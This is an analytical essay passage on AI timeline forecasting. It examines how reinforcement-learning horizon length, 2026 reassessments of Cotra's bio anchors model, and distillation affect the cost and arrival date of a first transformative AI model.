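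The Oxford Martin essay suggests that RL makes a model much better at the trained skill but adds little elsewhere, a problem that more compute might not solve. For example, DeepMind's agents trained on one Atari game usually got worse at learning another. A transformative model needs a wide range of skills, so if RL is this narrow, the first such model would need separate RL in many domains, and the costs would add up. Mistral's transfer from mathematics to programming is only weak evidence against this narrowness.

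### Does cost rise in proportion to the horizon?

Cotra's formula doubles the compute whenever $H$ doubles. Hilton and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of this with a toy task in which an agent names one handwritten digit after another. Each digit is independent of the last, so the task never gets harder. The researchers changed only how far ahead the algorithm looked when crediting an action with later rewards, from 1 step to 256. The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line with a fixed part:

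$$\text{samples} \approx a + b\,h$$

where $h$ is the number of steps. With a hypothetical $a$ of 1,000 and $b$ of 10, going from 1 step to 100 only doubles the requirement, from 1,010 to 2,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 50.

Because part of the cost is fixed, a forecast that multiplies a short-task cost by the ratio of horizons will come out too high. For very long horizons the cost becomes proportional to the horizon, but Hilton and colleagues don't know whether real tasks reach that point. Their toy task also leaves out exploration, which should make long tasks more expensive than the line suggests. They also found large differences between environments, with a model of a given size needing about 2,000 times more training on the video game Dota 2 than on the digit task with a horizon of 1.

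*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, reviews the wider evidence and weakly concludes that horizon length can't predict training compute in practice. A developer can do most of the training on short tasks and use the long one sparingly, so a forecast based on the long task's horizon overestimates the compute needed. Running a company has feedback loops of months or years, but much of what a manager learns probably comes from shorter ones. Nobody knows how to split a long task into short ones for a forecast, or how to weight the pieces. The researcher suggests considering a broad range of horizons but favoring the short end, since developers have repeatedly turned long problems into short ones.

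### Reassessments in 2026

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Including growth in chips and spending, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. A later version of the model gives 2030 with the corrected numbers.

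Alexander also argues that the horizon assumptions hardly matter, because the high and low estimates cancel out. They roughly cancel in the average, but they are far apart. Effective compute takes almost 13 years to grow from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ if it grows 3.6 times a year, and about 7 years if it grows 10.7 times a year. Faster growth makes the horizon less important, but 7 years is still a big difference in a forecast.

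He also rules out the short horizon because AI models can already do tasks that take people hours, but this confuses two measures with similar names. METR, a group that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%. This describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon describes how much data its training needed per useful lesson. A model could learn mostly from pretraining, with a very short effective horizon, and still complete day-long tasks. The rapid growth of METR's measure could even be a sign that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

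*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that reasoning models invalidated the forecast's method as well as its numbers. These models can get better results by thinking for longer, which Cotra's formula doesn't account for. One commenter on the post replies that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training. Both may be right, since extra thinking could let a capability appear earlier than the formula predicts, but at a price per use that few customers would pay.

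In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra reports that her January forecasts for software engineering, like her earlier predictions, already seemed much too conservative.

Forecasters still disagree about her argument on learning. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that companies are using RL to teach models individual skills, such as working in Excel, and that this will be pointless if models soon learn on the job. In that case, a developer would pay to train one model in the long-horizon skill of learning itself, instead of paying for RL in every domain.

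### First-model cost and average cost

A calculation shows how far apart the two prices can be. Suppose the developer wants ten models of the same size and pretrains each one separately, at 100 units per model. As in the earlier example, a set of traces costs 5 units and training a student on them costs 1. Assume, generously, that the students are as good as the teacher.

| RL on the first model | How the other nine learn | Cost of the first model | Average cost of the ten |
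|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (equal to pretraining) | Their own RL | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | Distillation | 200 | 111 |
| 1,000 (ten times pretraining) | Their own RL | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | Distillation | 1,100 | 201 |
| 500, with a small model doing part of the work | Distillation | 600 | 151 |

In the 1,000-unit case, distillation cuts the average cost to less than a fifth but leaves the first model's cost at 1,100. The first model's cost falls only in the last row, where RL on a smaller model replaces half of the large model's cost. A forecaster who mistakenly used the average of 201 would predict the first model about nine months too early if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about 16 months too early if it grows 3.6-fold.

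Sharing the cost can still make the first model arrive sooner by raising what a developer is willing to spend. A company that expects to sell ten models might pay 1,100 units for a teacher that it couldn't justify for one. Copying by competitors reduces this willingness, because the company pays the full 1,100 while its rivals pay only for traces and fine-tuning. Cotra's formula covers only the compute a model requires, so both effects belong in the part of a forecast that deals with spending.

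### When a capability exists and when it is cheap

Distillation has its clearest effect after the first model exists. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using AI at a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, with distillation as one of the main causes. In its example, rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. The same job costs $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

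Better algorithms and chips also contribute, so distillation doesn't explain the whole trend. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because models below some size may never become good general agents. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so a small model that matches the first transformative model on a test may not match it in practice.

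Cotra describes two ways a model could transform the economy, and the delay matters more for the first. The model could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require a price low enough for millions of users, so distillation could strongly affect when this happens. Or it could speed up research on other powerful technologies, which a few expensive copies might manage. At $50,000 a task, a laboratory could run 200 research tasks for $10 million without waiting for a cheaper distilled model.
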